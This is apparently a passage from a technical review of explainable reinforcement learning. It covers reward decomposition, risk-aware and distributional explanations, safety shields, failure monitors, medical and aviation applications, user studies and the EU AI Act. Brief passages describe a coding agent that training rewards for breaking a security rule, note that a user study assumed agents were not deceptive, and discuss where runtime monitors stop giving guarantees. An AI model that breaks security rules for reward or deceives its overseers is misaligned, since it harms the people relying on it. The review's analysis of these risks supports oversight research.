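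The students in the tank experiment had a 20-minute tutorial and up to eight minutes to study a choice among four targets, but an operator may train on a display for weeks and then have only seconds to read it in an emergency. A single session can't show whether the mental load of reward bars would fall with practice. Still, the students found the bars demanding even without an emergency, which is a good reason to test them under realistic time limits. The tendency to look at the bars instead of the map is also worth checking, because a doctor with the same habit would read the agent's chart and pay less attention to the patient.

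The stakes were also small. The online workers in the highway study earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer. Larger consequences might make people read more carefully or more willing to accept whatever lets them share the responsibility with a machine.

People also invent details to fill gaps in an explanation. In the survival game, participants decided that some gray ducks were evil robots, or that the agent was trying to escape from a cave. The disguised pictures encouraged this. Alabdulkarim and colleagues suggest that such creativity could help in games, but that it probably isn't good for doctors to invent reasons for an AI system's recommendations. The reasons professionals invent would be more plausible, and so harder for a colleague to catch.

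The warning about evidence carries over best. If people can feel sure of a wrong answer about Ms. Pac-Man, a manufacturer can't assume that a clinician who is confident in an explanation has understood it. Clinicians may judge their own understanding better than online workers do, but someone would have to measure that. As Gyevnar and Towers stress, an explanation that helps a researcher find a fault may not give a user the right amount of trust, so a test has to involve the intended audience and its actual task.

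Many operators have to decide whether to follow an agent's recommendation. They usually know the agent's goal already, because somebody has written it down. None of the experiments above asked people to accept or override an agent's decisions. Gyevnar and Towers come closest by proposing to score how well a person and an agent perform together, and they cite a study that measured how well people solved chess puzzles with the help of an agent's explanations.

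A joint score can reveal harm that a test of understanding would miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. An operator reads the explanations and overrides six of the ten wrong recommendations, which would look impressive in most studies. If she also overrides nine of the 90 right ones, the pair makes at most 87 correct decisions, fewer than the agent alone. Whether that outcome is worse depends on how serious the errors are, since nine needless delays may be acceptable if the other six overrides prevent overdoses.

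## Applied studies in safety-critical domains

Before an explanation can help an operator accept or override a decision, someone has to fit it to a real system. Researchers have tried this for robots, communication networks, process control and air combat, but nearly always in simulation, and they usually judged the explanations themselves. Three of the most detailed studies cover four decisions:

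| Task | What the agent decides | Reward components | Intended users | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | Which object to pick up, and where to grip it | Shape, color | Robot experts and the general public | Simulation |
| Landing | Where to touch down | Flatness, color | Robot experts and the general public | Simulation |
| Extended reality | How much data to send each user | Delay, packet delivery, data rate | Network engineers | Simulation |
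| Water tanks | How hard to run two pumps | Level errors in two tanks, control effort | Process-control experts | Simulation |

None of the three studies tested its explanations on the people they were meant for.

### Robots that choose where to act

A robot arm normally moves in small steps, which are hard to explain one at a time. If several objects lie to the left of the gripper, an observer can't tell from "move left" which one the robot will pick up. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by making each action a complete grasp or landing at one pixel of an image. The grasping image has 320 × 160 pixels, so the agent compares 51,200 possible grasps. A separate network for each reward component gives every pixel a value, and the agent acts at the pixel where the sum of these values is highest. As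 in drQ, all the networks learn from the same next action, so their values describe one policy.

The simulated arm has to pick cubes out of a mixture of cubes and bowls. A cube earns 1 point for shape and a bowl earns none. Color earns from 0 points for red to 1 point for purple. The agent made the best available choice in 90.9% of grasps, compared with 87.6% for an agent trained on the undivided reward.

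In the landing task, a spot earns 1 point if it slopes by no more than 5 degrees, and another if it is also colored rather than gray. A colored spot that is too steep therefore earns nothing for color, so a low color value doesn't necessarily mean the spot is gray.

Lu and colleagues present the component values as bar charts, as sentences made from templates, or as answers from ChatGPT. The simplest template names the largest component of the chosen action as the main reason for choosing it. One of their own examples shows how this can mislead:

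| Grasp | Color | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (blue cube) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| A (blue cube) | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| B (red cube) | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

The chosen grasp beats the runner-up, A, only on shape, because A scores even higher on color. The template would still give color as the main reason.

The values also look too low. Under the published rules, a blue cube earns 0.8 for color and 1 for shape, and no reward is negative, so a grasp that reliably picks one up should be worth at least 1.8, not 1.073. The agent evidently ranks grasps well enough to choose correctly, but an engineer shouldn't read its component values as the rewards to expect.

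Iucci and colleagues (2021) applied reward decomposition to human-robot collaboration, where the person who needs the explanation may be working next to the robot. A worker holding one end of a heavy part can't stop to read a bar chart, which is better suited to an engineer reviewing a recording.

### Data rates in a shared network

In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues, 2024), three users share a base station, one using augmented reality, one virtual reality and one cloud gaming. Each user's agent sets the data rate of the codec, the software that compresses the video. Higher rates allow better pictures but can overload the network. The agents share a reward with components for delay, packet delivery (the proportion of data packets that arrive) and data rate. For each component, every agent receives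 the worst-served user's score. This discourages the agents from serving one user badly to benefit the others, but the component values can't show which user is worst served.

Packet delivery had the highest average component value in almost every case, and Iturria-Rivera and colleagues conclude that it matters most to the agents' decisions. This doesn't follow because, as in Lunar Lander, a component can have a high value without influencing the choice. For example, the published delay thresholds are in seconds, possibly a misprint, since the quality index they come from uses milliseconds. If the code also used seconds, nearly every data rate would earn the full reward for delay, and the delay component would be large even though it had almost no influence on the choice.

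The study also introduces a new way to compare actions. The usual reward difference explanation (RDX) compares two actions, which is awkward when an action is one of many settings on a dial. The new measure instead compares the current setting with all higher settings together, or with all lower ones. For each component, the published formula finds the setting where that component is highest, then subtracts the component's average over the settings above it (or below it). Suppose an agent can choose between three data rates:

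| Data rate | Packet delivery | Data-rate reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 20 Mbps | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 30 Mbps | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The agent chooses 20 Mbps. Compared with 30 Mbps, this gains 5 points for packet delivery and loses 1 for data rate. Under the new formula, packet delivery gains 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 and data rate gains 0, so the disadvantage disappears. The formula can never produce a disadvantage, because a component's average can't exceed its maximum. It has the same flaw as HRA, which is that it uses the best action for each component separately. Iturria-Rivera and colleagues report that their agents' choices had no disadvantages and take this as a sign that the choices were superior, but a badly trained agent would get the same result.

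The decomposition helped with training. The best version of the system gives more weight to components with high or variable rewards as it learns. It reduced packet loss by 67.9% on average and delay by 33.3% compared with a simple threshold rule. However, the published comparison doesn't include the same algorithm with an undivided reward, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the decomposition.

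Iturria-Rivera and colleagues suggest that engineers could use component values to investigate failures, and note that the network would need a logging system to do this. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* warns that generating explanations takes computing power, memory and time. It would therefore make sense for a network that must respond in milliseconds to store the values and prepare the explanations later.

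The same survey recommends drQ for agents that choose how to encode a radio signal, a choice that trades speed against errors. These agents typically pick from a short list of options based on a few measurements, so the method should suit them. But the survey cites no system that uses drQ this way, and it describes explainability in wireless systems as being at an early stage.

Feit and colleagues have applied reward decomposition to self-adaptive software, which reconfigures itself while it runs, for example by adding servers when traffic rises. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) also cites a 2023 user study of explainable reinforcement learning for adaptive systems by Metzger, Laufer, Feit and Pohl. Software engineers are promising users for this kind of explanation because, unlike a controller on shift or a doctor at a bedside, they can change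 the reward, rerun the system and see whether they understood it.

### Aircraft and air traffic

Saulières describes a study by Saldiran and colleagues that shows which type of reward dominates in each tactical region of close air combat. A pilot or instructor could use this to see where the agent is mainly attacking and where it is mainly protecting itself, without stepping through hundreds of decisions. But a region where attack makes up 51% of the value looks the same as one where it makes up 99%, even though a small error in the estimates would be enough to change the first region's label.

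*BVR Sim* (2026), an air-combat simulator, lets developers plot each term of the reward separately, including terms for altitude, missile evasion and survival. These plots are simpler than component values because they show only rewards the agent has already received. If an aircraft flies into a missile, the plot records the loss, but only a component value from before the hit could show whether the agent expected it. Developers could usefully compare the received rewards with the component values, as the Sony researchers did for Lunar Lander.

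*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) compares the average total reward of the agent's chosen action with that of the alternatives over 1,000 simulated episodes. When the agent shoots, for example, shooting earns more on average than the other actions would have. This is evidence that the agent usually shoots at the right time, but it doesn't explain why the agent shoots in any particular engagement.

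*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) applies reward decomposition to air traffic control, together with saliency maps and an analysis of the aircraft's path. SESAR, a European program for modernizing air traffic management, partly funded the work. The paper's conclusions cover what the agent prioritizes and whether it respects safety constraints. They don't establish whether the explanations help controllers make better decisions, which would require a trial with controllers.

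### When a language model writes the explanation

TalkToAgent, which Kim and colleagues built for the four water tanks, lets users ask questions in ordinary language. Pumps feed the tanks, and the agent has to keep the water in the two lower ones at set levels. When a user asks what the agent is trying to achieve, TalkToAgent simulates the future with the rewritten reward code, and a language model turns the resulting chart into a short answer.

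The rewritten code is the first place where new errors can enter. The original reward is:

reward = −(100 × e₁² + 100 × e₂² + u²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the scaled errors in the two water levels, and u is the size of the change in the pump settings. If e₁ is 0.1, e₂ is 0.2 and u is 0.3, the components are −1, −4 and −0.09, which total −5.09. If the model left out the factor of 100 in the second component, that component would be −0.04 and the total −1.13. An engineer could catch such mistakes automatically by running the old and new code on the same recorded data and comparing the totals. But if the model swapped the names of the two tanks, the totals would still match, and the explanation would attribute each tank's penalty to the other.

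TalkToAgent uses a language model to check generated code, but the checker's published instructions only cover alternative policies that users ask about. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the reward decomposition was correct. They say the results behind the written answers are fully reproducible because they come from predefined functions. That can't be entirely true of the reward decomposition, because a language model writes its code and could write it differently next time. Saving and approving one version of the code would solve this.

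The written answers can also overstate what the chart shows. In one example, a user asks what the agent is trying to achieve in the long run. The system answers that the agent is prioritizing the second tank, citing the large negative reward for that tank just after the action. However, both tanks have the same weight in the reward, so the large penalty shows only that the second tank is further from its target. To show that the action was meant to help the second tank, the system would have to compare that action with a different one.

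The phrase "in the long run" is also misleading. The discount factor is 0.9 and each step lasts 20 seconds, so a reward 400 seconds away has only 12% of the weight of an immediate one. An answer about the agent's long-term aims is therefore about the next few minutes, which a plant manager thinking about the whole shift might not realize.

Language models can also write fluent explanations of wrong numbers. Kim and colleagues found and corrected an error in the tool that measures how much each input influences the agent. They say that the correction didn't affect their main conclusions, but nothing in the original written explanation would have alerted a user to the error. In the grasping study, ChatGPT received a list of differences that didn't match the component values in the same prompt:

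| Comparison | Shape difference in the prompt | Correct difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen grasp minus A | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Chosen grasp minus B | −0.279 | −0.229 |

The published conversation covers only B, and ChatGPT correctly answers that the grasp was chosen for its higher color value despite its lower shape value. The differences listed for A, however, make the chosen grasp worse on both color and shape. If asked about A, ChatGPT might have pointed out the contradiction or invented a reason. It would be safer to calculate the differences in ordinary code and display them next to the text.

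Everyday words can also take on a different meaning in TalkToAgent than the user intended. If a user asks why the agent doesn't behave more conservatively, the system simulates actions that change more gradually. An operator might have meant something else, such as keeping the tanks well below the brim. The answer could then be correct for gradual pumping but not address the operator's concern.

TalkToAgent improves on ordinary contrastive explanations in one respect. It can show how the water levels would change if an alternative action continued for several minutes, or if a simple on-off controller took over. This is closer to what people mean by "why didn't you do it my way?" than changing a single action.

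### Treatments that doctors rarely give

There appears to be no clinical study in which doctors used reward decomposition or one of these temporal explanations, even though suitable rewards exist. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a popular test case for reinforcement learning, and the rewards used in sepsis studies often have several parts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) used the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, its agent chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward depends on survival, the SOFA score (a measure of organ failure) and lactate, a substance in the blood that is usually higher in septic patients. For mechanical ventilation, the reward in *medDreamer* (2025) depends on oxygen saturation, blood pressure and survival.

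Separate component values could reveal a conflict between improving survival and lowering lactate. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) adds 15 points for survival and subtracts 15 for death. At each step, it also subtracts up to 2 points if lactate rises and adds up to 2 if it falls. Suppose dose A lowers lactate by enough to earn 1 point more than dose B, but reduces the chance of survival by two percentage points. Without discounting, the lower chance of survival subtracts 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. Dose A would still score 0.4 points higher, so the agent would recommend it, although more patients would die. The RDX would show this conflict, which a doctor could not detect from the totals alone.

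Designers can avoid this conflict by rewarding only survival. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a reward of 100 points if the patient survives 90 days and −100 if the patient dies. Such a reward is simpler and harder to specify wrongly, but it makes learning less efficient and value estimates less certain, and it has no separate components for reward decomposition to use.

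It is harder to check whether the forecasts are right. An agent in a simulator can try a treatment and observe the result, but a medical agent learns from records of what doctors chose. An engineer can therefore check a forecast directly only against patients whose doctors happened to choose the treatments in the forecast. The further ahead the forecast reaches, the fewer such patients there are.

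For a rough idea of the numbers, suppose that doctors agree with the agent's policy 60% of the time at each decision, independently of earlier decisions, and that only 1% gave the alternative that the explanation compares it with. Of 17,898 patients, the expected number whose treatment matches the forecast would be:

| Length of forecast | Agent's recommended treatment | Rare alternative, then agent's policy |
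|---|---|---|
| 1 decision (4 hours) | 10,739 | 179 |
| 4 decisions (16 hours) | 2,320 | 39 |
| 12 decisions (48 hours) | 39 | Fewer than 1 |

These figures include patients of every age and condition, so far fewer would resemble the patient in question. A forecast of lactate four hours after a common dose is fairly easy to check, whereas a two-day forecast for a rare dose rests almost entirely on the model's assumptions. A bar chart could show both with the same apparent precision.

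Even a large number of matching patients might not show whether a dose helps. Doctors may save an unusual dose for patients who look especially ill in ways the database doesn't record. If many of these patients die, the agent may learn that the dose is dangerous when it helped. Its explanation would then give a high risk of death as the reason for rejecting the dose, and the records would seem to confirm it.

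An agent's recommendations have more data behind them when it stays close to normal practice. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes a study that kept the agent close by letting the policy change only slowly during training. But doctors probably most need an explanation when the agent recommends something unusual, which is also when there is the least evidence to check it against. A display could at least state how many similar patients received each treatment, and leave out the forecast when there were too few.

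*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MedGym, which includes a simulated sepsis environment built from the same hospital database that the 2017 study used. Researchers could use such an environment to test whether a temporal explanation correctly predicts what happens to simulated patients. If the records contain almost no examples of a treatment, however, the simulated effects of that treatment are also guesses. MedGym also allows treatments to last for different lengths of time, so temporal explanations would need to be expressed in hours instead of steps.

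### Which agents the methods can explain

drQ and the usual form of TRD need an agent that learns a value for each action and has the split built in. TPD and the method that Kim and colleagues use can explain an existing agent, but TPD needs enough data on the actions in question, and the other method needs the reward code and a simulator.

Many agents don't estimate a value for each action. PPO, a common training algorithm, learns to estimate how good a situation is overall and uses that estimate to adjust the policy. An engineer could divide the estimate into components to show the predicted risk in a given situation. The components wouldn't show whether braking was less risky than driving on, unless the engineer also had a model of what each action leads to.

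Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text or computer commands, present a further problem. Developers often train them with GRPO, which has no value network. The model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. An agent trained this way has no estimate of future reward for reward decomposition to divide.

The *training signal* can still be split, because each attempt's score is often a sum. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point if its program passes the tests, and loses points for computing costs and for breaking a security rule:

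| Attempt | Tests | Cost | Security | Total | Total minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.85 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.85 |

Attempt 2 breaks the security rule but still scores above the group's average, so training makes that behavior more likely. Relative to the average, it gains 0.5 for the tests and loses 0.1 for cost and 0.25 for security. A developer who saw this breakdown could increase the security penalty before the agent learned to break the rule. The breakdown would help explain how the agent came to break the rule, but not what the agent expected to happen when it later did so in deployment.

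An engineer could explain one of the agent's decisions by restarting the task from that moment many times with each of two actions, as in the test suggested for Atari games, and comparing the average of each reward component. With 100 runs per action, an estimated 5% chance of a security breach would have a standard error of about two percentage points. If each run took half an hour, comparing two actions would take 100 hours of computing. The runs would need a sealed copy of the environment, because an agent with access to real email accounts would send real messages on every run.

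## What expected values leave out of a high-stakes decision

A chart of component values can make a 5% chance of a security breach look trivial, though it would worry most managers. The coding agent's penalty for a breach is half a point, so the risk contributes −0.025, a quarter of the −0.1 for computing costs. Anyone accountable for the decision needs to know how likely a serious harm is and whether the action breaks a rule. They also need some assurance that the reward covers what matters and that the present case resembles those the agent learned from.

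### A certain cost and a rare disaster

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. With the first, it is certain to lose 10 points at step 5. With the second, it has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points at step 5 and otherwise loses nothing. If both losses belong to the same reward component, the two actions have identical charts, by component and by time, and every entry in the reward difference explanation (RDX) is zero.

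The charts are correct, because an agent that maximizes expected reward has no preference between the two actions. But a hospital that could put up with a small delay every day might not accept a 1% chance of a death. *Explainable reinforcement learning* isn't the only field with this problem. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it in general terms, two actions can have the same expected return and very different risks. Other summaries of the same two actions do differ:

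| Summary | Certain cost | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Component value, without discounting | −10 | −10 |
| Expected reward at step 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Chance of any loss | 100% | 1% |
| Chance of losing more than 100 points | 0% | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 0 | 99.5 |
| Narrowest range with at least 95% of outcomes | −10 only | 0 only |

The simplest remedy is to show event probabilities, which temporal policy decomposition (TPD) already does. Saulières describes an earlier method, by Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew, that explains an action by its probability of success. But the user has to define events by their severity. Someone who asked only about the chance of any loss would see 100% for one action and 1% for the other, and would pick the 1% action even though it risks disaster. The probabilities also have to be accurate to well under one percentage point, but TPD's largest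 errors for running out of fuel in the taxi task were 17 and 34 points.

*xSRL* shows risk separately from task reward, arguing that reward decomposition was not designed to explain safety. It trains one network to estimate future task reward and another to estimate the future cost of safety violations. The second estimate is still a discounted expected value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 1, a certain violation ten steps away scores 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of an immediate one.

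### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning replaces the Q-value with the full range of possible returns and their probabilities. It uses the same one-step relationship as ordinary Q-learning:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ r + γZ(s′, a′)

Z is the random return, and its average is the Q-value. The D above the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. For the certain loss, the distribution of Z has a single spike at −10. For the rare disaster, it has a tall spike at 0 and a small one at −1,000.

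This distribution covers the total return, so it doesn't show what kind of loss is possible. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* estimates a separate distribution for each component, although the components are learned by the network rather than defined in advance. It then combines the distributions by convolution, which gives the correct distribution for the total only if the components are independent.

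Reward components are often not independent. Suppose a drone crashes on 10% of flights, losing 100 points, and delivers its parcel on all the others, earning 50. The true chance of ending with −100 is 10%. Convolving the two reward distributions treats crashes and deliveries as independent, so it includes flights that both crash and deliver, and gives only a 1% chance of −100. The average is 35 points either way, so comparing averages would not reveal the error.

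Ruggeri and colleagues left full distributions for each future step to later work. Salomonsson has since built this extension of TPD in a thesis and tested it on balancing a pole and on tilting antennas in a simulated Ericsson mobile network. The method can explain a finished policy or choose actions itself, and when choosing actions it performed about as well as standard algorithms. This result is encouraging, but average performance is a poor check on the probabilities of rare outcomes. Rare outcomes are also hard to learn. In 100 recorded uses of the action with the rare disaster, there is a 37% chance that the disaster never happens, in which case a network trained on those records could not learn to predict it.

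Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, start from the same problem of equal averages. Their method explains which features of an observation make an agent more or less certain of its return. It measures uncertainty by the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and splits it into two parts:

Var(G | visible) = Var(Q | visible) + E[ Var(G | everything) | visible ]

G is the return, and "visible" stands for the features the agent is allowed to see. The first part of the variance comes from what is hidden. For example, a parked truck might block the view of a road that is equally likely to be empty or occupied. If the agent expects 10 points when the road is empty and −10 when it isn't, the hidden road contributes a variance of 100. Looking behind the truck would remove that part. The second part comes from chance in the environment, such as another driver's unpredictable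 choices, and it remains even when the agent sees everything.

The method then gives each feature a Shapley value, which is the reduction in variance from revealing that feature, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. Farhadyar and colleagues tested it on tic-tac-toe and 4 × 4 Minesweeper, where they could calculate the exact values. For the part of the variance due to chance, the rank correlation with the exact values was between 0.69 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Both comparison methods scored lower. As Farhadyar and colleagues point out, a good ranking doesn't show that the amounts are right. The order could be correct even if every variance were half its true size.

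Another drawback of variance for safety is that it treats gains and losses alike. Take a third action that loses 20 points 99% of the time and gains 980 points the other 1%. Its average is −10 and its standard deviation is 99.5, the same as for the rare disaster, but it can never lose more than 20. Someone worried about disasters needs to know the probability of a large loss, which can't be determined from the variance alone.

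### Intervals around a prediction

Ruggeri and colleagues also proposed adding confidence intervals to TPD's predictions with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin for new predictions. An engineer sets aside, say, 99 runs, measures how far each prediction was from the result, and takes the 90th smallest error as the margin. The result of a new run then falls within that margin of the prediction with at least 90% probability, even if the predictor is bad, though a bad predictor gets wide margins. The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means it comes from the same conditions.

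*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) does this for an agent's total return. It fits a return distribution on one part of the data and uses the rest to set the interval. Because recorded runs are finite, the method combines the rewards from a limited number of steps with an estimate of later rewards. It is meant for evaluating policies, so it gives one interval for the whole return from a given state. No published version appears to give an interval for each event at each step, which a TPD chart would need.

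For rare harms, an interval can make things worse. In the last row of the table, a 95% interval for the rare disaster could contain only 0, because the disaster falls within the 5% of outcomes that the interval may leave out. The dangerous action would then look safer than one with a certain loss of 10. An interval that must include a one-in-a-hundred loss needs coverage above 99%. At 99.5% coverage, this method needs at least 199 calibration runs to give a finite margin.

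The coverage is also an average over all runs. If 95% of runs are routine and the other 5% are emergencies, an interval that is right in 94% of routine runs and only 14% of emergencies still has 90% coverage overall. An operator facing an emergency would probably assume that the 90% applies to it.

### Rules that no saving can outweigh

Reward decomposition presents safety as one item in a sum, so a large enough gain in the other items can outweigh it. Suppose driving on instead of braking earns a car 5 points for saving time but raises the chance of a collision from 0% to 8%. With a penalty of 50 points per collision, the RDX shows +5 for time and −4 for collision, so the car drives on. The explanation is accurate, but if the law or the manufacturer limits collision risk, saving time is not a valid reason to exceed that limit.

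Raising the collision penalty helps, but with any finite penalty, other rewards can still outweigh some risk of collision. A very large penalty also magnifies errors in the estimated collision probability. At a million points per collision, an error of 0.001 percentage points changes the value by 10 points, twice the value of the time saved.

A shield enforces the limit directly. It is a separate program that removes actions from the agent's list of options before the agent chooses. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield that needs a model of the environment, with the probability of each next state, and a safety rule written in formal logic. For every action, it calculates the risk of breaking the rule within h steps:

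risk(s, a, h) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) risk(s′, h − 1)

Here risk(s′, h − 1) is the probability of a violation if the agent behaves *as safely as possible* from the next state onward. The shield blocks any action whose risk is above a user-set threshold. A state is "safe" if every action passes, "critical" if only some do, and "dangerous" if none do. In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the least risky action. In an "unsafe" state, the agent has already broken the rule.

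The resulting table of permitted actions can be enormous, so Rieder and colleagues explain it with three small trees. In their example, an operator asks why a car at position 3 may not keep its speed when there is an object at position 7:

- The first tree classifies the state. It is critical because the object is between 3 and 10 meters away.
- The second tree gives the permitted actions. Only braking is allowed because the distance is less than 5 meters.
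- The third tree shows the consequences of the blocked action. If the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5, and from there even braking leads to a collision within two steps.

In a test on a grid of slippery ice with holes, the limit on the probability of falling into a hole was 7.5%. The third tree shows why the agent is not allowed to move north from one square. It contains the most likely paths into a hole, added until their combined probability exceeds the limit. Those paths add up to 8%, so the full risk is at least that high.

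For the car that saves 5 points by driving on, reward bars would show what it gains and what it risks. The shield's explanation would show that the 8% risk exceeds the 7.5% limit, but not the time saved. An inspector checking compliance needs the shield's explanation. A developer would still want the reward bars, because the shield's explanation doesn't cover why the agent prefers one permitted action to another. The bars should come from an agent trained with the shield in place. Otherwise, the component values describe the expected rewards of a policy that takes actions the shield will block.

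The trees are much smaller than the table. On a simulated three-lane highway, the table had 232,216 entries, while the first tree had 57 nodes and the second averaged about 45. Rieder and colleagues measure how easy an explanation is to understand by its size, and leave a user study for later.

Even a correctly working shield can permit more danger than its threshold suggests, because the threshold applies to one decision at a time. Suppose each step along the edge of a hole carries a 5% chance of a fall, and the agent could walk away at any moment without risk. Each step is within the 7.5% limit, but over ten steps the chance of a fall is about 40%. A threshold of zero, which Rieder and colleagues used for the highway, avoids this problem but works only if the model is accurate. If the real ice is twice as slippery as the modeled ice, the calculated risks are too low, and the trees will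 present them as clearly as they would present correct ones.

### When the reward leaves something out

All of these charts use the reward that the designer wrote. For example, an agent that positions ambulances might be rewarded only for a low average response time. It could then move the last ambulance out of a remote valley and into the city, where most calls come from. The component values would show a large improvement in response time and no disadvantage. These values may be accurate for the policy and still be a poor justification for the move, because the reward has no component for leaving people without cover.

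Reward decomposition has an advantage over a single Q-value because its chart makes the objective visible. A county official who would never read the code might notice that the chart has only one bar and ask about the valley. In Lunar Lander, the component values similarly drew attention to the weight of the shaping rewards. TPD offers more because its outcomes don't have to be part of the reward, so the official could ask for the probability that a call from the valley waits more than 30 minutes.

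Some evidence suggests that explanations help engineers repair an objective. In *SIA*, Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) explained agents that use forecasts to control mobile networks. They found that biases in the reward design led to counterproductive policies and that the forecasts were sometimes poorly aligned with the decisions. A redesigned agent achieved a 9% higher average bitrate in video streaming. In another task, dividing a radio network among services, a module that adjusts the agent's actions raised the reward by 25% without retraining.

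The first result is more relevant to the problem of a wrong objective, because engineers value a higher bitrate whatever reward they gave the agent. A 25% higher reward is an improvement only if the reward is right. *SIA* also uses symbolic explanations rather than reward decomposition, so it shows that explanations can expose a badly chosen reward, but it does not show that bar charts of component values will.

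### Situations unlike the training data

A car that learned to drive only on dry roads may brake too late in the rain. If its component values come from the same training, they will show a low risk of collision when the risk is highest. A separate TPD predictor trained in the same dry-road simulator would also show a low risk. An operator might feel reassured that the policy and both explanations agree, although none of them was trained on wet roads. Medical records have a similar gap where doctors rarely give a treatment.

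Learning the full distribution of outcomes doesn't solve this problem. The car's network could predict a narrow range of outcomes on an unfamiliar road because the range was narrow on every road it has seen. Researchers call this kind of ignorance epistemic uncertainty, and Farhadyar and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover it.

One response is to have a separate monitor stop the agent before it fails. Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, use conformal prediction for this and test it on simulated walking robots and on quadcopters avoiding obstacles. The guarantee works for any policy, but only while new episodes are exchangeable with the calibration episodes, so it no longer holds when conditions change, for example when it starts to rain. Katz and colleagues report that without exchangeability, the rate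 of failures the monitor missed rose relatively gradually, but they observed this in simulations and it is not guaranteed.

Developers can also deliberately search for unfamiliar situations. With *xSRL*, they use a graph of the agent's behavior and risk estimates to plan attacks on the agent. Attacking one agent at a rate of 50% reduced its safety by about 72%. They then patched the agent without retraining it, by adding a shield or a safer policy. Such attacks can uncover weaknesses before deployment, but only to the kinds of disturbance that developers try.

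### Whether explained advice improves decisions

An explanation could make people more willing to follow an agent's advice without improving their decisions. If the advice is good, the two effects look the same. A study can separate them only if some of the advice is wrong and the researchers record how people respond to it.

*ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) came close to this with a game in which 28 people played a taxi driver. At each step, an agent predicted where passengers would appear and advised a move. It explained its advice with a map of the city, where colors showed the ratio of expected passengers to available taxis and an arrow in every square showed the agent's preferred move. Darker arrows marked squares where the choice mattered more. Players could also see which inputs had most influenced the prediction for a given square.

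Each player played twelve steps with these explanations and twelve with saliency maps made by LIME, a widely used method. With the new explanations, players chose in 27% less time (p = 0.007) and were more satisfied. They also earned 98.2 points, compared with 90.2 with LIME. The paper's abstract lists this among the benefits, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The 8-point difference is smaller than the 10 points for one extra drop-off, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 17.

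The study also compared two explanations without including a group that received the advice alone, so we can't tell whether either explanation helped. The saliency maps may have been a weak baseline because players had to read five of them at each step. Schleibaum and colleagues recorded how often players followed the advice but don't report the result. They also don't report what the agent would have earned by itself, so players who did well may simply have obeyed it. They assumed throughout that the agent was rational and not deceptive, which is reasonable for a first test but leaves out irrational or deceptive agents, the case that matters most for oversight.

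*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a small study in which five medical experts judged nine blood cell classifications, six of which were wrong. The classifications came from an image classifier, not a reinforcement learning agent. Although the experts could see an uncertainty score for each classification, they agreed with the wrong answer in 12 of 30 responses.

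When the researchers then added explanations of where the uncertainty came from, the experts became more confident in correct answers with low uncertainty and less confident in wrong answers with high uncertainty. The researchers don't claim the same improvement for wrong answers with *low* uncertainty, which are the ones an operator most needs help with. The study included only five experts and nine images, but it suggests that displaying uncertainty may not be enough to prevent overreliance. Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man goal experiment were also often confident and wrong, and they had less expertise.

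### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these needs legal requirements for high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those used in listed areas, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and those that are safety components of certain regulated products.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the organizations using it can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly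 affects them. The organization that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of the three articles prescribes a particular kind of explanation. A chart of component values could help with Article 13 if the provider also documents how accurate the values are and whose policy they describe. Without that information, the chart might well make the output harder to interpret correctly. For Article 14, event probabilities and a shield's trees seem more useful than reward bars, because a supervisor deciding whether to intervene needs to know what could go wrong and which limit applies. The provider would still have to show that supervisors notice bad advice.

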